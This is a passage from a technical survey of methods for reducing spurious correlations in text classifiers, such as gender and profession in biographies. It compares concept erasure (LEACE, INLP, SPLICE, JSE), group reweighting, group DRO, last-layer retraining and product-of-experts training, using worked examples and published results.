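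Fitting the eraser on other data avoids these problems. If gender and profession are independent in that data, the covariance with gender is (0, 1), so LEACE deletes x₂ and keeps x₁. A classifier then trained on the correlated biographies can use only x₁ and gets 98% accuracy in every group. In this idealised setting, it would do so even if it were trained only on male professors and female nurses. The biographies used to fit the eraser need gender labels, and someone has to know that gender and profession are unrelated in them. Biographies of nurses alone would also work, provided some of the nurses are men. This approach therefore still needs texts in which the signal doesn't predict the label, but only to fit the eraser.

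### Probes that learn the wrong property

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that even a good probe for gender may use profession, including under conditions that should favour a probe that ignores it. They assume that separate coordinates encode the signal and the task, and that a linear rule can predict z perfectly from the signal's coordinates alone. Using the task coordinates therefore does not improve accuracy.

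The proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which use the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained for long enough. Suppose that among the points nearest the boundary, the task coordinates line up with the signal. Tilting the boundary a little towards the task coordinates moves it further from all of those points, and the other points are far enough away that they don't limit the margin. The tilted probe has a larger margin, so training produces it.

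A small invented case makes the tilt visible. Each biography has a gender coordinate and a profession coordinate:

- female nurses are at (1, 1) and male professors at (−1, −1)
- female professors are at (3, −1) and male nurses at (−3, 1)

The gender coordinate alone classifies everyone's gender correctly, with a margin of 1. The rule "gender coordinate plus profession coordinate is above zero" also classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, the largest possible. A max-margin probe therefore gives profession as much weight as gender. One INLP step with these weights moves every female nurse and every male professor to (0, 0), so no classifier can distinguish the two groups afterward.

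Kumar and colleagues use this lemma to show that INLP's first step mixes the task coordinates with the signal coordinates, and that later projections can't undo the mixing. If the probe uses only task coordinates, the step damages those coordinates and leaves the signal coordinates unchanged. Each further step that removes a new direction shrinks the vectors, and enough steps can reduce them to zero.

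They prove a related result about adversarial removal, an older approach that trains the classifier together with a probe for z and trains their shared representation to make the probe fail. Under similar assumptions, some representation that still depends on the signal gives the probe the same accuracy as an ideal representation would, but gives the main classifier a larger margin. With some further assumptions, the combined training objective also scores this flawed representation better than the ideal one.

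Kumar and colleagues started with a "clean" classifier, one that doesn't use the signal. They trained it by fine-tuning RoBERTa on texts with a single value of z, such as MultiNLI pairs without negation words. They then fitted INLP on data in which z varied and applied it to the representation, leaving the classifier frozen. A good removal method should change nothing here, because the classifier doesn't rely on the signal. They varied how often label and signal agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

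On a two-class version of MultiNLI (contradiction or not), INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier to random guessing at every level of agreement except 50%. On two Twitter tasks, where the signals were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. In a synthetic task, where the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen" and the signal was sentence length, accuracy fell to 50% at all levels of agreement, and sooner when the correlation was stronger.

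Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy drops can leave a classifier that relies on the shortcut more than the original did. Kumar and colleagues found this on the synthetic task, where they could change a sentence's length and measure the effect on the prediction. With 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. At that point, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had for the original classifier.

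Adversarial removal did no better. It reduced reliance on negation words on MultiNLI without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the other datasets. The probe's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to roughly the rate at which label and signal agreed, then levelled off. Because the label alone predicts the signal that well, the probe would reach this accuracy even if removal were perfect, so the plateau doesn't show whether the signal is gone.

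To measure reliance on real data, where nobody can edit the signal so easily, they propose a spuriousness score. It compares a classifier f with a clean one on the minority groups, those in which label and signal disagree:

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(\text{minority})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{minority})}\right|$$

The score works for ordinary shortcut use, but it can miss the reversed bias in the two-number example. With x₁ alone as the clean classifier, the unerased fit scores 0.08 and the erased one 0.02, so the erased classifier looks cleaner even though it gives gender more than twice as much relative weight and misclassifies over a third of the examples in the common groups. Worst-group accuracy over all four groups would reveal this bias.

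Later work on images supports the claim about probes. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on an image classifier's activations. For each object, they trained a second probe whose positive examples were images that the first had wrongly flagged. None of the second probe's training images contained the object, yet it averaged 74% accuracy at detecting it, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for chance. Some similarity between the two probes was inevitable, because the first was used to select examples for the second, and each had only 50 positive and 50 negative training images. Still, things that tend to appear with the object were enough to produce most of the ordinary probes' advantage over chance.

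Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on probes will fail in similar ways. LEACE, which came a year later, computes a covariance instead of training a probe, so the argument about margins doesn't apply to it. But the two-number example shows that LEACE can still do the same kind of damage because the signal and label are correlated.

### Preserving the covariance with the label

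If erasing z also removes information about y, one response is to write the preservation of y into the problem. SPLICE, the method that Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters introduced in 2025, looks for the smallest edit that satisfies two constraints:

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

The first is the usual guardedness condition, which fixes the kernel of P (the set of vectors that P sends to zero). The second requires the edited representation to have the same covariance with the target label as the original, which constrains the range of P (the set of vectors that P can produce). The closed-form solution resembles LEACE's, but it projects at an angle that leaves the label's directions unchanged, so it needs labels for y as well as z.

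There is no solution if the column spaces of Σ_xz and Σ_xy share a nonzero vector, because a matrix can't send that vector to zero and also leave it unchanged. When y and z each have two values, this happens exactly when one covariance is a multiple of the other. Perfect confounding causes this, but so does any nonzero correlation between gender and profession if the representation records gender and contains information about profession only through gender.

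SPLICE also can't recover information that LEACE loses. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proved that if two projections have the same kernel, linear classifiers refitted after each one make identical predictions, provided the refitting uses no regularisation and the loss has a unique minimum. Both projections discard the same differences between texts, so an invertible linear map turns one set of edited vectors into the other, and the classifier's weights can absorb that map. LEACE, SAL and SPLICE all have the same kernel, so under these conditions the choice between them doesn't affect the refitted classifier's predictions.

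In the two-number example, SPLICE returns

$$r(x) = \frac{x_1 - 0.8\,x_2}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the same surviving score as before, multiplied by 2.8 to restore its original covariance with profession. The noise grows with it, and accuracy in the common groups stays at 62%. The mean squared change to the representation is 9.7, against 2.0 for LEACE. The SPLICE paper acknowledges in general terms that the method prioritizes preserving the covariance and may distort the vectors a good deal to do so.

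The choice of range can matter if one refits with a penalty on large weights or doesn't refit at all. For the first case, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters fine-tuned BERT to tell professors from other people in Bias in Bios. They varied how often the label agreed with gender, from 50% to 90%, and tested on data without the correlation. At 90% agreement, the squared length of the covariance with the label fell to 7% of its original value after LEACE and 0.1% after SAL. SPLICE preserves this covariance by design, and it had higher average and worst-group accuracy than the other two as the correlation grew. The same happened on a dataset of toxic and harmless comments in English, German and French, where they erased language and varied the share of toxic comments that were in English.

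These gains depend on the penalty. LEACE and SAL leave the label's direction so small that a classifier needs large weights to use it, and the penalty discourages large weights. With a very weak penalty, the differences between the methods on Bias in Bios were indistinguishable from zero, as the theorem predicts. On the full dataset, where the 28 occupations are less strongly tied to gender, the three refitted classifiers were statistically indistinguishable even with a penalty. All were about 81.5% accurate, with true positive rate gaps of 12.9 to 13.3 points, down from 14.2 without erasure.

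Retraining a language model's last layer is usually impractical, so the researchers tested Llama models without refitting. They had the models continue prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and recorded the odds of "he" against "she". Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual gender score, which separates "waiter" from "waitress". The researchers erased the stereotype information and tried to preserve the factual gender information. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

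| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE keeps far more of the factual effect than SAL does, and more than LEACE. In the two Llama 2 models, however, it increased the factual effect by more than half rather than preserving it. This may have the same cause as the enlargement in the two-number example. The stereotype effects all end up slightly below 1, which suggests the same overcorrection as in that example, but the published figures have no error bars, so this is uncertain.

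Winobias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right profession. SPLICE improved accuracy on this test more than the other projections did for two of the three models, but SPLICE did worse when applied to more layers.

### Removing a different direction

If the kernel decides what a refitted linear classifier can use, protecting the label requires a different kernel. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, had already tried this. Their method, JSE, assumes that the directions for the signal and the directions for the task are at right angles. It works as follows:

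1. Fit two logistic regressions at once, one for z and one for y, with the constraint that their weight vectors are perpendicular.
2. Project out the direction for y and repeat, until no task direction remains. The latest direction for z is now perpendicular to everything that the procedure has attributed to the task.
3. Remove this direction from the original vectors and start again, until no direction for the signal remains.

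The method assigns a direction to the signal if the direction passes two statistical tests. It must predict z better than always guessing the more common value, which INLP also requires, and it must predict z better than it predicts y. The second test is new and keeps the method from discarding a direction that mainly carries task information. The method uses similar tests to identify the directions that belong to the task.

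In the two-number example, the perpendicular constraint keeps the gender probe from using x₁. An unconstrained gender probe gains accuracy by tilting towards x₁, but under the constraint this forces the profession probe to tilt away from x₂, when tilting towards x₂ would have made it more accurate. The best compromise is for neither probe to tilt, so JSE removes x₂ and the classifier gets 98% in every group. The researchers' simulation was similar, with 20 dimensions and a correlation of 0.8 between the two features. JSE found a single direction for the signal, while INLP found directions that mixed the two features and removed task information too.

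Keeping x₁ sacrifices guardedness, because in the example's training population x₁ alone still predicts a person's gender correctly 88% of the time by revealing their profession. That is acceptable if the goal is a classifier that works equally well for male and female nurses, but not if gender has to be hidden from whoever receives the vectors. In that case, the losses under LEACE are part of hiding gender.

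The assumption that the two concepts lie in perpendicular directions may also fail. In the earlier LEACE example, x₂ was the sum of profession and gender, so recovering gender meant computing x₂ − x₁, which is not perpendicular to x₁. Holstege and colleagues argue that high-dimensional representations usually have room for perpendicular directions that capture most of each concept, but they have no test for whether a given model has such directions.

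JSE beat INLP, RLACE and LEACE on two image datasets, especially when the correlation was strong. The text task was to detect contradiction in MultiNLI, with two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence as the spurious signal. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the correlated data, JSE only matched LEACE and RLACE. They suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap. When they fine-tuned BERT only on pairs without the exclamation marks, JSE caused no loss, while the other methods did more damage as the correlation grew.

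They also report that in photographs of birds, where the background was the signal, INLP, LEACE and RLACE made the classifier much worse at common combinations, such as land birds on land, than at rare ones. This fits the reversed bias in the two-number example. They saw a similar pattern on their other datasets.

SPLICE and JSE both require the user to specify which label to protect. Avitan and colleagues point out that the other concepts worth preserving are usually unknown. This is one reason MANCE restricts where the vectors may move and uses no labels for what to keep. But MANCE still trains its probe on z alone, so when z and y coincide in the fitting data, it cannot distinguish which of them to erase, even with that restriction.

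### Where erasure helped

Fan, Tian and colleagues found almost none of this damage in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025). They studied document search and clustering, where embeddings tend to group texts by source or language even when the user cares about topic. They used LEACE to erase source or language from the embeddings of ten models and measured how well the edited vectors matched documents by content.

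Erasure improved nearly every score, some by a large margin. One task was to take a German or Italian summary of a Swiss court case and find the summary of the same case in the other language. With the largest multilingual E5 model tested, the correct summary ranked first 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% after. Clusters of congressional bills and newspaper articles also matched hand-labelled policy topics better for all ten models. Search improved more when the main direction of variation in the embeddings accounted for more of the total variance, and in the court data that direction corresponded almost exactly to language.

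To check for side effects, Fan and colleagues also applied two erasers to embeddings of unrelated texts from a standard benchmark. One eraser had been fitted on bills and newspapers, the other on legal summaries from two publishers. Performance stayed the same or rose slightly on legal search, news search and judging whether sentences have similar meanings.

The court results match the two-number example's prediction for an eraser fitted on independent data. Many of the Swiss cases appear in both languages, and for the rest the researchers dropped one version at random, so you can tell little about a case's subject from its language. Their mathematical argument also assumes that content and source are uncorrelated, and they warn that the projection may alter content that depends on the source. The benchmark tests suggest little general damage, but each eraser removes only one direction out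 of several hundred, and the tests don't separately measure damage to content correlated with the source.

Source and topic are probably correlated in the bills and newspapers, since Congress and the press are unlikely to cover policy topics in the same proportions. Erasure improved clustering there anyway, so it can still help under a moderate correlation when the signal dominates the representation. It did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had contributed only a handful of texts. Fan and colleagues also note that an earlier team had mixed results when it used LEACE to remove language information from a search system, possibly because short queries behave differently from whole documents.

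## Reweighting and rebalancing by group

Unlike projection, which edits the representation, reweighting changes the training data so that gender no longer predicts profession. The representation still contains gender, but using gender doesn't lower the classifier's loss.

Reweighting avoids the reversed bias that erasure produced in the two-number example, because it doesn't have to hide anything. If male nurses and female professors get enough weight to make profession and gender independent, the best classifier in that example uses only x₁, the number that records profession. But reweighting relies heavily on a small number of exceptions.

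### The weight that breaks the correlation

Let p(y, z) be the share of the training data in each group. The aim is a new distribution q that keeps the overall share of each label and of each signal value, makes the two independent, and leaves the texts within each group as they are. That means q(y, z) = p(y)p(z). The average loss under q is a weighted average over the original data:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \sum_{y,z} p(y)\,p(z)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid y,z] = \sum_{y,z} p(y,z)\, w(y,z)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid y,z], \qquad w(y,z) = \frac{p(y)\,p(z)}{p(y,z)}$$

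In the made-up population of 1,000 biographies, p(y) and p(z) are always 0.5, so the numerator is 0.25.

| Group | Biographies | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 450 | 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |
| Female nurses | 450 | 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |
| Female professors | 50 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 250 |
| Male nurses | 50 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 250 |

In the unweighted data, learning that a biography describes a woman multiplies the odds of "nurse" by 9. After reweighting, it leaves the odds unchanged, and the classifier correctly labels the female professor whom ERM mislabelled.

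The weights make the training loss noisier, because a few people now count for a lot. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average if the loss varied about as much in every group:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.556^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

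For a population balanced like this one, the formula reduces to 4a(1 − a)n, where a is the share of examples in which signal and label agree. If agreement rises to 99%, the ten remaining exceptions each get a weight of 50 and together carry half the total weight, and the effective sample size drops to about 40. At 100%, two groups are empty, so calculating their weights would mean dividing by zero, and there are no exceptions left to upweight.

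Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, derive a slightly different weight, 1 / (K · p(z | y)), where K is the number of signal values. The two weights are the same when all values of z are equally common. Otherwise, Zhou and Zhu's weight breaks the correlation and also makes the values of z equally common within each class. In practice, most people also do this by giving every group the same total weight.

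The two sets of weights differ greatly on MultiNLI, where only 7% of hypotheses contain one of the four negation words. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the size of each group, from which the weights can be calculated. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, needs a weight of 3.2 to make the label independent of negation words and 22.6 to give every group the same total weight. The effective sample size falls from 206,175 to about 191,000 with the first set of weights and to about 28,000 with the second.

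### Networks that fit every example

Weights affect which examples a model fits poorly when it can't fit them all. But a large network can fit every example, and once the loss on every biography is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 5 and others by 0.56 changes very little.

Reweighting the training examples provably does not change the final boundary of logistic regression on separable data when there is no penalty on large model weights. Training converges to the max-margin boundary, which depends only on the nearest points, and positive example weights do not move those points. Sagawa and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which reweighting also had little effect on neural networks unless they were regularised. Regularisation here means anything that stops a network from fitting the training data perfectly, such as a penalty on large model weights or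 ending training early.

A network can label every male nurse in its training set correctly without learning what nurses do. Idrissi and colleagues show how this happens in a simulation with one strong spurious feature, one weaker genuine feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. A classifier trained with ERM used the spurious feature for the common groups and memorised the exceptions from their noise features. New exceptions have different noise, so the classifier got them wrong. Reweighting fixed this only if training stopped at the right moment.

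Subsampling is less fragile than weighting. It keeps all of the smallest group and randomly cuts every other group to that size before training. In the made-up population, this leaves 50 biographies per group, or 200 in total. With 99% agreement, it leaves 20 in total. Weighting gives larger effective sample sizes, 360 and 40 respectively. But deleting points can change which ones lie nearest the boundary, so subsampling works even when the classifier fits all the remaining data.

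*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to equalise group sizes lowers the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A max-margin boundary depends on extreme points, and the most extreme of 450 points tends to lie further out than the most extreme of 50. Unequal group sizes therefore push the boundary towards the smaller group.

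Idrissi and colleagues compared group-balanced reweighting, subsampling and ordinary training on two image datasets and on MultiNLI and CivilComments. When they considered only weakly regularised models, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and by 1.5 for subsampling. It also fell by 9.4 points for ordinary training, so most of the fall for reweighting isn't specific to that method. Still, reweighting's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 4.9 points to 2.3.

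They also point out that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. People usually implement the weights by drawing examples from each group equally often, with replacement. One pass over the made-up population draws about 250 times from each group. That covers nearly all of the 50 male nurses but only about 190 of the 450 male professors, so stopping after one pass roughly amounts to subsampling.

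### Group DRO

Fixed weights give each group the same influence, but some groups are harder than others and may need more. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

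Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to 1, and alternates between updating the weights and updating the model:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is a step size. Rescale all the weights to sum to 1 again.
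3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters using the same example, with the gradient multiplied by q_g.

Suppose all four groups of biographies start with a weight of 0.25 and η is 0.1. A male nurse's biography with a loss of 2 raises his group's weight to 0.289 and lowers the others to 0.237 each. A male professor's biography with a loss of 0.1 would raise his group's weight only to 0.252. Groups that the model keeps getting wrong gain weight until it starts to get them right. An earlier version of the algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

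If the loss is convex in the parameters, suitable fixed weights can take the place of group DRO, but finding them amounts to solving the group DRO problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

Group DRO is as vulnerable to perfect fitting as fixed weights are, because a model with zero loss on every example also minimises the worst group's loss. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT to convergence on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ERM. When they stopped training after a few passes through the data, it was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ERM. Larger weight penalties worked well on their image datasets but not for BERT.

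Even with regularisation, small groups overfit more than large ones. An optional correction adds C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the user tunes. The added term is three times as large for a group of 50 as for a group of 450. The correction cut the worst-group error by more than a third on one image dataset, but when C was too large, the small groups did well at the expense of the large ones.

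### How simple balancing compared

By 2021 there were many of these methods, and Idrissi and colleagues tested whether the complicated ones were worth using. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method, with five runs per setting. Averaged over the four datasets, subsampling came within 1.7 points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy and reweighting within 2.1. Subsampling took about an eighth as long as group DRO per pass through the data.

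The gap came mostly from MultiNLI, where group DRO beat every other method by more than 8 points. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that balanced sampling did slightly worse than ERM there, and suspected that it overemphasised the rare group. Idrissi and colleagues think the negation shortcut is too mild to need such drastic rebalancing. Subsampling to equal groups keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 sentence pairs. The weights above support this explanation, because equal groups require a weight seven times as large as independence does. Neither comparison tested the milder weights, which would be the obvious thing to try.

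All the methods the researchers compared used group labels on the validation set to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. When the researchers used average accuracy for these choices instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. Even if a method trains without group labels, much of its score may therefore still depend on the group labels used in validation.

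In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the confounder in natural-language prompts and project its direction out of the representation. They report beating the best existing baselines, with a worst-group gain of over 20 points over ERM on CivilComments. But ERM is a weak baseline, and its results vary between papers. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is 61.3% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments and 55.6% in another paper with the same kind of model. A comparison with well-tuned subsampling would be a better test of whether the 2021 finding still holds.

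### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that most of the damage happens in the last layer. On this view, ordinary training learns features for both the profession and the gender, and the last layer then gives too much weight to gender. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), corrects only those final weights:

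1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data, ignoring groups.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it, which is called the encoder.
3. Take a small labelled dataset that the encoder hasn't trained on, and subsample it so that all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a logistic regression from the encoder's output to the label on this balanced data.

To use more of the data, the researchers repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets and average the weights. The balanced set is often small compared with the number of features, so they add a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. On CivilComments, where groups overlap, they assign each comment to the smallest group that contains it.

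Kirichenko and colleagues report that refitting on the original training examples works less well. This is probably because the encoder has partly memorised those examples, so the rare groups are easier to separate in them than in new texts.

DFR takes minutes, has one setting to tune, and roughly matched group DRO on their benchmarks. Only the small dataset needs group labels, and the main training set can lack the rare groups altogether if the small dataset contains some examples of them. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava used DFR with groups from their automatically generated programs and reported the same worst-group accuracy on CivilComments as with hand-labelled groups.

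Reweighting depends on the encoder separating the classes by something other than the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A classifier trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on its worst group. It scored 94% on the same birds against plain grey, so it had plenty of information about the birds themselves. However, the network may have learned to recognise birds from its earlier training on a large general image collection. The analogue for text is a pretrained language model such as BERT.

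A harder test used networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a more complex picture in the bottom half, and the task was to classify the picture. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting the last layer on balanced data fixed this when the picture was another digit or an item of clothing. When it was a photograph of a car or truck, the refitted layer did much worse than a network trained on the photographs alone. If the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images, refitting worked for all three kinds of picture.

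An encoder trained only on perfectly confounded data may never learn a difficult feature, and no choice of final-layer weights can make up for that. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that even features the encoder has learned sometimes disappear towards the last layer. They refit the classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

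### Product of experts

Some shortcuts are easier to model than to turn into groups. Word overlap in MultiNLI comes in degrees, and it can't simply be erased, because comparing the words of two sentences is part of the task. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, handle such cases with a product of experts:

1. Train a small bias-only model that sees nothing but the shortcut. For word overlap, its inputs include the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise.
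2. Freeze it and train the main model as half of a pair. For each example, multiply the two models' probabilities class by class, rescale them to sum to 1, and compute the loss on the result.
3. At test time, throw the bias-only model away and use the main model alone.

With b for the bias-only model's probabilities and p for the main model's, the training prediction is

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

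For the made-up biographies, the bias-only model would use only gender and give odds of 9 to 1 that a woman is a nurse. For the same female professor, the two models together learn to produce the correct overall odds of 9 to 5 for "nurse". Since the bias-only model already contributes odds of 9 to 1 for "nurse", the main model has to contribute the odds of 5 to 1 for "professor" that her work gives. The main model then classifies her correctly when it is used alone at test time.

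At first this amounts to reweighting. While the main model still gives each class equal probability, the two models together give a female nurse a 90% chance of being a nurse and a male nurse 10%. The main model then receives error signals of 0.1 and 0.9, the same 1 to 9 ratio as the group weights of 0.56 and 5. The ratio changes as the main model learns. The drawback is also similar to that of reweighting. Clark and colleagues note that examples the bias-only model already gets right teach the main model little, which in effect shrinks the training set.

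The argument assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known:

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x_{\text{rest}}) \; \frac{p(y \mid x_{\text{bias}})}{p(y)}$$

Clark and colleagues leave out p(y) because their classes are equally common or because they want to remove any preference for common classes anyway. To test the independence assumption, they started each MultiNLI hypothesis with an artificial token that usually indicated the label. In one version, a second marker showed whether the token was reliable, but the bias-only model was not given this marker. The main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's prediction whenever the marker showed that the token was random. Used alone in these cases, the main model gave the class named by the token an average probability of 22.5%, although a model that ignored the token would have given it 33%.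 This is a reversed bias, like the one erasure produced in the two-number example.

Their remedy is to multiply log b by a learned factor g(x), so that the main model can adjust the bias-only model's influence on each example. This fixed the artificial case. On real data, g often shrank towards zero and the main model learned the shortcut, so the researchers added a penalty to keep the bias-only model from being ignored. They tuned this penalty on the test sets because they lacked suitable development data, so the scores with it are somewhat optimistic.

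They also compared the pair with a simple reweighting scheme that weights each example by 1 minus the probability the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. This works with two classes, and in the made-up population it again gives the ratio 1 to 9. It nearly failed in a three-class test where the artificial token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so the token usually ruled out one wrong answer. The bias-only model almost always assigned the correct label a probability of about 50%, which made the weights nearly uniform.

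Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting in general needs some examples without the bias. That is true, but 3% of the examples in this test lacked it. Weighting by p(y)p(z)/p(y, z) would have given those examples a weight of about 11 and the rest 0.7, and the token would no longer have predicted the label. The scheme used in the test failed because it summarised each example by a single probability and ignored which token was present.

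These methods require someone to know the shortcut well enough to build a model of it. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the bias-only model with a weak general-purpose one, which is meant to learn the shortcuts on its own.

### Wrong or coarse groups

Balancing equalises the recorded groups, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose 10% of the gender labels in the made-up population are wrong, at random. Of the 900 people whose gender is the usual one for their profession, 90 are now recorded as exceptions, along with 90 of the 100 real exceptions. Half of the recorded male nurses and female professors are therefore mistakes, and balancing gives them the same high weight as the real ones. After balancing, true gender still agrees with profession 74% of the time, and the correlation between them has fallen only from 0.8 to 0.49.

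Coarse groups cause a different problem. For group-based training on CivilComments, Idrissi and colleagues followed earlier work in merging the eight identities into one yes-or-no attribute for whether a comment mentions any of them. In an invented example with two identities and 1,000 comments about each, toxic comments make up 20% of the merged group. Balancing raises that to 50% by giving each toxic comment a weight of 2.5 and each harmless one 0.625.

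| Comments that mention | Toxic | Harmless | Share toxic before | Share toxic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity A | 300 | 700 | 30% | 63% |
| Identity B | 100 | 900 | 10% | 31% |

Balancing the merged group leaves the odds of toxicity 3.9 times as high for identity A as for identity B, because every toxic comment in the group gets one weight and every harmless comment gets another. A classifier can therefore still treat A as a sign of toxicity relative to B.

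Imperfect groups work better in practice than these calculations might suggest. Reweighting and subsampling with the merged attribute each still raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by about 10 points. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can keep worst-group accuracy high when the groups are imperfectly specified. Removing part of a correlation may be enough if the genuine features are strong.

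### Several shortcuts at once

If a dataset contains two shortcuts and someone balances only one, the classifier may rely more on the other. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built an image dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. Both the background and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, agree with the label 95% of the time. The researchers tested many remedies, including ones that use shortcut labels, and found that existing methods tend to reduce reliance on one cue while increasing it on another.

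Some of this can happen without any change in how the classifier treats the second cue. Suppose the website that a biography comes from also agrees with the profession 90% of the time, and is unrelated to gender within each profession. A female nurse's biography is on a site that mostly lists professors. Her described work favours "nurse" by 5 to 1, her gender favours "nurse" by 9 to 1, and the website favours "professor" by 9 to 1. Gender and website cancel, so the classifier labels her correctly. Balancing gender leaves only her work and the website, so the odds become 9 to 5 for "professor" and the classifier mislabels her.

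Li and colleagues measure reliance on a cue by how far accuracy drops in groups where only that cue is unusual. By that measure, the classifier now relies more on the website, even though the weight it gives the website has not changed.

Networks may also rely less on one cue when another is available. *MiMu* (2025) reports that image classifiers trained with both a background and a watermark shortcut relied less on the background than those trained with the background shortcut alone. If networks do this generally, removing one cue would make them rely more on the others. Both papers used images, though, and text classifiers may behave differently.

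Balancing can even strengthen the second correlation in the data itself, if the exceptions are unusual in some other way. Suppose the website agrees with the profession for 60% of the common biographies but for 95% of the male nurses and female professors, perhaps because most of these come from two professional directories. Before balancing, website and profession agree in 64% of all biographies. After balancing, the exceptions carry half the weight, and the weighted agreement rises to 78%.

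The direct solution is to balance all the shortcuts jointly, but each new two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups, and the rarest groups shrink fast. In Li and colleagues' dataset, only 0.25% of the training images have both an unusual background and an unusual object. If shortcuts are independent within each class and each agrees with the label 90% of the time, balancing each one multiplies the effective sample size by 0.36. For 1,000 biographies, the effective sample size falls to 130 with two such shortcuts, 47 with three and 6 with five.

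Ravuru and Srivastava avoid these tiny groups by balancing the data for each shortcut separately and pooling the results. The pooled set is larger, but it isn't necessarily balanced for any of the shortcuts, because the examples chosen to balance one can still contain the others.

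## Results on text classification

Most scores for these methods come from separate papers, which differ in their encoders, training settings and ERM baselines. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published a more direct comparison that tested projection, reweighting and several other remedies on the same classifiers, with largely the same definitions of the shortcuts. The best method on CivilComments was one of the worst on MultiNLI.

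### Models, shortcuts and methods

Ravuru and Srivastava used the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers, with three random seeds for each. For the first task, they trained on MultiNLI and also tested on HANS, where word overlap does not predict the answer. The second task was CivilComments, scored by the lowest accuracy among the usual 16 groups.

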